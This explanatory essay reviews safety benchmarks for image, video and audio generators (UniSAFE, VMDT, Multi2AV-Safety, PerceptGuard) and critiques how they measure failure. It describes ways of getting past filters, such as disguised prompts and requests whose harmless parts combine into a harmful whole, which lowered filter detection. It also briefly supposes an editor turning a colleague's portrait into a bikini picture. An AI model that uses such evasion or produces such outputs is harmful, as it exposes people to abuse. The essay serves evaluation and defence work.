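A model can pass a safety test because it can't do what the tester asked. Show-o, an older open model, failed on 15.5% of UniSAFE's typed instructions but on none of the same instructions presented as images of text. It probably couldn't read the images, rather than having learned to refuse them.

OmniGen2's low failure rates for combined pictures and editing in several steps may have the same cause. On average, the open models failed less often than the commercial ones on both tasks, and the researchers suspect that the open models often didn't understand the instructions and drew something arbitrary.

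To separate safety from incompetence, the researchers introduced a self-awareness score. They asked each model whether its own output was unsafe and counted how often its answer matched the outside judge's. They reasoned that a model with robust safety training should recognise harm, while one that produces a harmless picture by accident should not.

The score doesn't achieve this separation. Let f be the share of outputs that the judge calls harmful, h the share of those that the model recognises, and a the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly calls harmful. Then

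self-awareness = f · h + (1 − f) · (1 − a)

A model that calls everything safe has h = 0 and a = 0, so its score is 1 − f. If it draws so badly that only 10% of its pictures are harmful, it scores 90% without recognising any of the harmful ones. The researchers would classify it as "robustly safe", because it combines low risk with high self-awareness.

GPT-5 had the lowest risk of all the models but also a low self-awareness score. Since it produced few harmful outputs that it could have missed, it must have labeled many harmless ones unsafe, possibly because the harmful request appeared next to its harmless answer and it judged the two together.

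A more direct method would pair each harmful scene with a harmless version, such as the boy at the party with a bottle of lemonade. If a model completes only 30% of the harmless versions and produces the harmful scene 17% of the time, its failure rate among the scenes it can draw is about 0.17 / 0.30, or 57%. The 30% is invented, but the example shows that a model with a modest overall failure rate could still fail on most of the harmful scenes it is able to draw.

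UniSAFE also reports that more capable models are more dangerous, with a correlation of 0.53 between skill at generating images and failures on images. That correlation is based on four models, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would show one at least as strong, in either direction, almost half the time. It also seems to use only images generated from text. With the average failure rates the paper lists for these four models, the correlation is −0.28.

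### Harms that appear only in motion

A video can be harmful even if every frame is harmless. A rapidly flashing light can trigger a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy, although each frame shows only a bright or a dark room. A threat can also develop over several shots, none of which is threatening on its own.

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included both kinds of risk in a test of seven video generators. It used 780 prompts, some openly harmful and some disguised, in 13 categories. Amazon's Nova Reel produced harmful clips for 10% of the prompts, Luma for 17% and Pika 2.2 for 40%. Four open models never refused, and their rates ranged from 24% to 36%.

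Nova Reel's low rate came mostly from refusals. It let through only 37% of the prompts, and about a quarter of the clips it made were harmful, similar to the best of the open models. Disguised prompts produced fewer harmful clips than undisguised ones in six of the seven generators. Potter and colleagues attribute this to the generators' limited abilities rather than to better safety.

GPT-4o judged each clip from ten frames, a method that may miss the harms specific to video. Its verdicts agreed with people's 86% of the time. The clips lasted less than ten seconds, so ten evenly spaced frames would be up to a second apart. If a light flashes exactly five times a second and the frames are one second apart, every frame catches it at the same point in its cycle, and the light looks equally bright in all ten. Detecting five flashes a second takes more than ten frames a second, or over 100 frames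 for a ten-second clip.

VMDT also tests for faults that users didn't ask for, which most safety benchmarks leave out. Potter and colleagues gave the generators 1,086 prompts on topics such as occupations, hiring and historical figures, and measured who appeared in the clips. On the stereotype prompts, Nova Reel scored 0.10 for favouring men and CogVideoX-5B scored 0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means balance. But Nova Reel had the worst score for historical accuracy, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is best, while the other six models scored between 0.28 and 0.32. Google's Gemini had similar trouble with historical pictures.

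### When sound joins the picture

Harmless video and audio can also mislead when combined. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of footage of a routine military exercise with an invented commentary that describes an invasion. The footage could be genuine, and the commentary alone could come from a radio play.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of such combinations. It tests generators that make video with sound, using all 11 ways of combining two or more of text, images, audio and video in a request, but these are only 11 of the 225 pairings. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a smaller benchmark, covers one of the 11, with 392 pairs of an image and a text prompt.

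Jiang and colleagues used 11,024 harmful requests. Of these, 1,450 had only parts that were harmless alone, and 7,224 combined harmful and harmless parts. The failure rates were 91.7% for LTX-2, 78.8% for daVinci-MagiHuman, 73.2% for MiniMax-H3 and 34.0% for Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards. They tested daVinci-MagiHuman on only four of the 11 combinations and MiniMax-H3 on ten, so the four rates aren't fully comparable.

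Seedance's failure rate varied widely with the combination of inputs. It failed on 65.9% of requests that combined text, audio and video, but on 5.5% of those that combined an image, audio and video. Every combination with text had a higher failure rate than every combination without it. Across all the requests, the rates work out at 45% with text and 17% without. The reason may simply be that a written instruction specifies more clearly what to generate. Testing only one combination could therefore have given a failure rate far above or below Seedance's average.

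Seedance also relied heavily on refusals. Experts labelled 32,592 clips, about 4,300 fewer than were requested from the four generators. If all the missing clips were refusals by Seedance, it made about 6,700 clips, roughly 56% of them harmful.

Jiang and colleagues first had three AI models judge the clips. The models were unanimous on only 62% of them and missed harm that came from sound and picture together. The researchers therefore had three trained experts label every clip. The experts were unanimous on 96%, so people could apply the definition of harm consistently even where the AI models could not. Expert labeling takes a lot of work, however, because each new version of a generator needs thousands of new labels.

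Adding harmless material to a harmful request also makes the request harder for filters to detect. Jiang and colleagues kept one harmful part fixed and added more and more harmless ones. The share of requests caught by Qwen3-Omni, a general model used as a filter, fell from 79% to 60%, and the share caught by GuardReasoner-Omni, a model built for filtering, fell from 73% to 56%.

They then trained their own filter, PerceptGuard, to treat a combination as something different from its parts. For requests with only harmless parts but a harmful whole, the training adds the penalty

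max(0, 0.2 + highest risk of any part − risk of the whole)

Suppose the filter gives the photograph of the boy a risk of 0.05, the beer 0.10 and the whole request 0.15. The penalty is then 0.15, and training raises the risk the filter gives the whole request. The penalty disappears once that risk reaches 0.30, but the filter blocks only requests above 0.5. It therefore also needs ordinary training on requests that people have labelled as harmful.

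PerceptGuard caught 86% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.6% of 550 harmless ones. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 72% and wrongly flagged 24%. The same team designed PerceptGuard and the benchmark, so an independent test might give a less favourable result.

### What has changed since 2023

Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations of generative AI published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023, and found none that tested generated video. The vast majority tested only text, and four covered audio output.

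The tests were narrow in other ways too. Of the 95 that dealt with toxic content or the portrayal of social groups, 23% measured links between occupations and two genders. Rauh and colleagues attribute part of this to the reuse of two sets of sentences. Researchers had built them to test whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to, and others later adopted them as general tests of social bias. OpenAI's tests of the image generator DALL·E 2 then followed the same pattern.

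Rauh and colleagues suggested converting other kinds of output into text as a quick way to fill the gap in testing, but warned that this loses information. Transcripts, such as those used in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, leave out tone of voice. An image-captioning program can also add errors. If it tends to describe anyone on a motorcycle as a man, a test based on its captions will show a bias that the pictures may not have.

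More benchmarks have tested generated video since then. Jiang and colleagues list seven earlier ones, the first from 2024, and VMDT is another. None of the seven lets a request include sound or video. Most benchmarks also still score single outputs in isolation, a gap that Rauh and colleagues had already pointed out. Such scores can't show whether a clip deceives anyone, or whether a voice makes a lonely user more dependent. Those questions need studies of people, like the four-week trial of ChatGPT's voices.

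Most of the new tests still measure misuse, apart from VMDT's prompts about occupations and historical figures. Rare cases of misalignment show up only in very large numbers of ordinary requests. If one farewell card in 10,000 turned a colleague's portrait into a bikini picture, a test with 1,000 ordinary edits would probably find nothing.

### What developers' own tests leave open

A developer can test its whole product, including filters that outsiders can't inspect, before anyone uses it. But OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 gives no separate figure for fake nudes of real people. Because its tests use hostile prompts, they also don't measure how often an ordinary user, such as the woman with the farewell card, would get a bad result.

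The card's failure rates are also hard to compare with outside tests. The Sunburst model in Images 2.5 failed on 1.09% of OpenAI's prompts, while GPT-5 failed on 26.4% of UniSAFE's requests for a picture from text. The gap may partly reflect progress between the two systems, but it could also come from differences in the prompts or in the definition of an unsafe picture, as with the two election audits that reached opposite results. OpenAI could narrow down the causes by running a public benchmark on each new version and publishing the result next to its own test results.

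Video and animation need additional tests. For Sora 2, OpenAI checked prompts, frames and transcripts of the sound. These checks can pass the footage of the military exercise and the invented commentary separately, unless another check compares the two. The same problem could affect image products. Images 2.6 also makes short looping animations, which can flash even if each frame is harmless.
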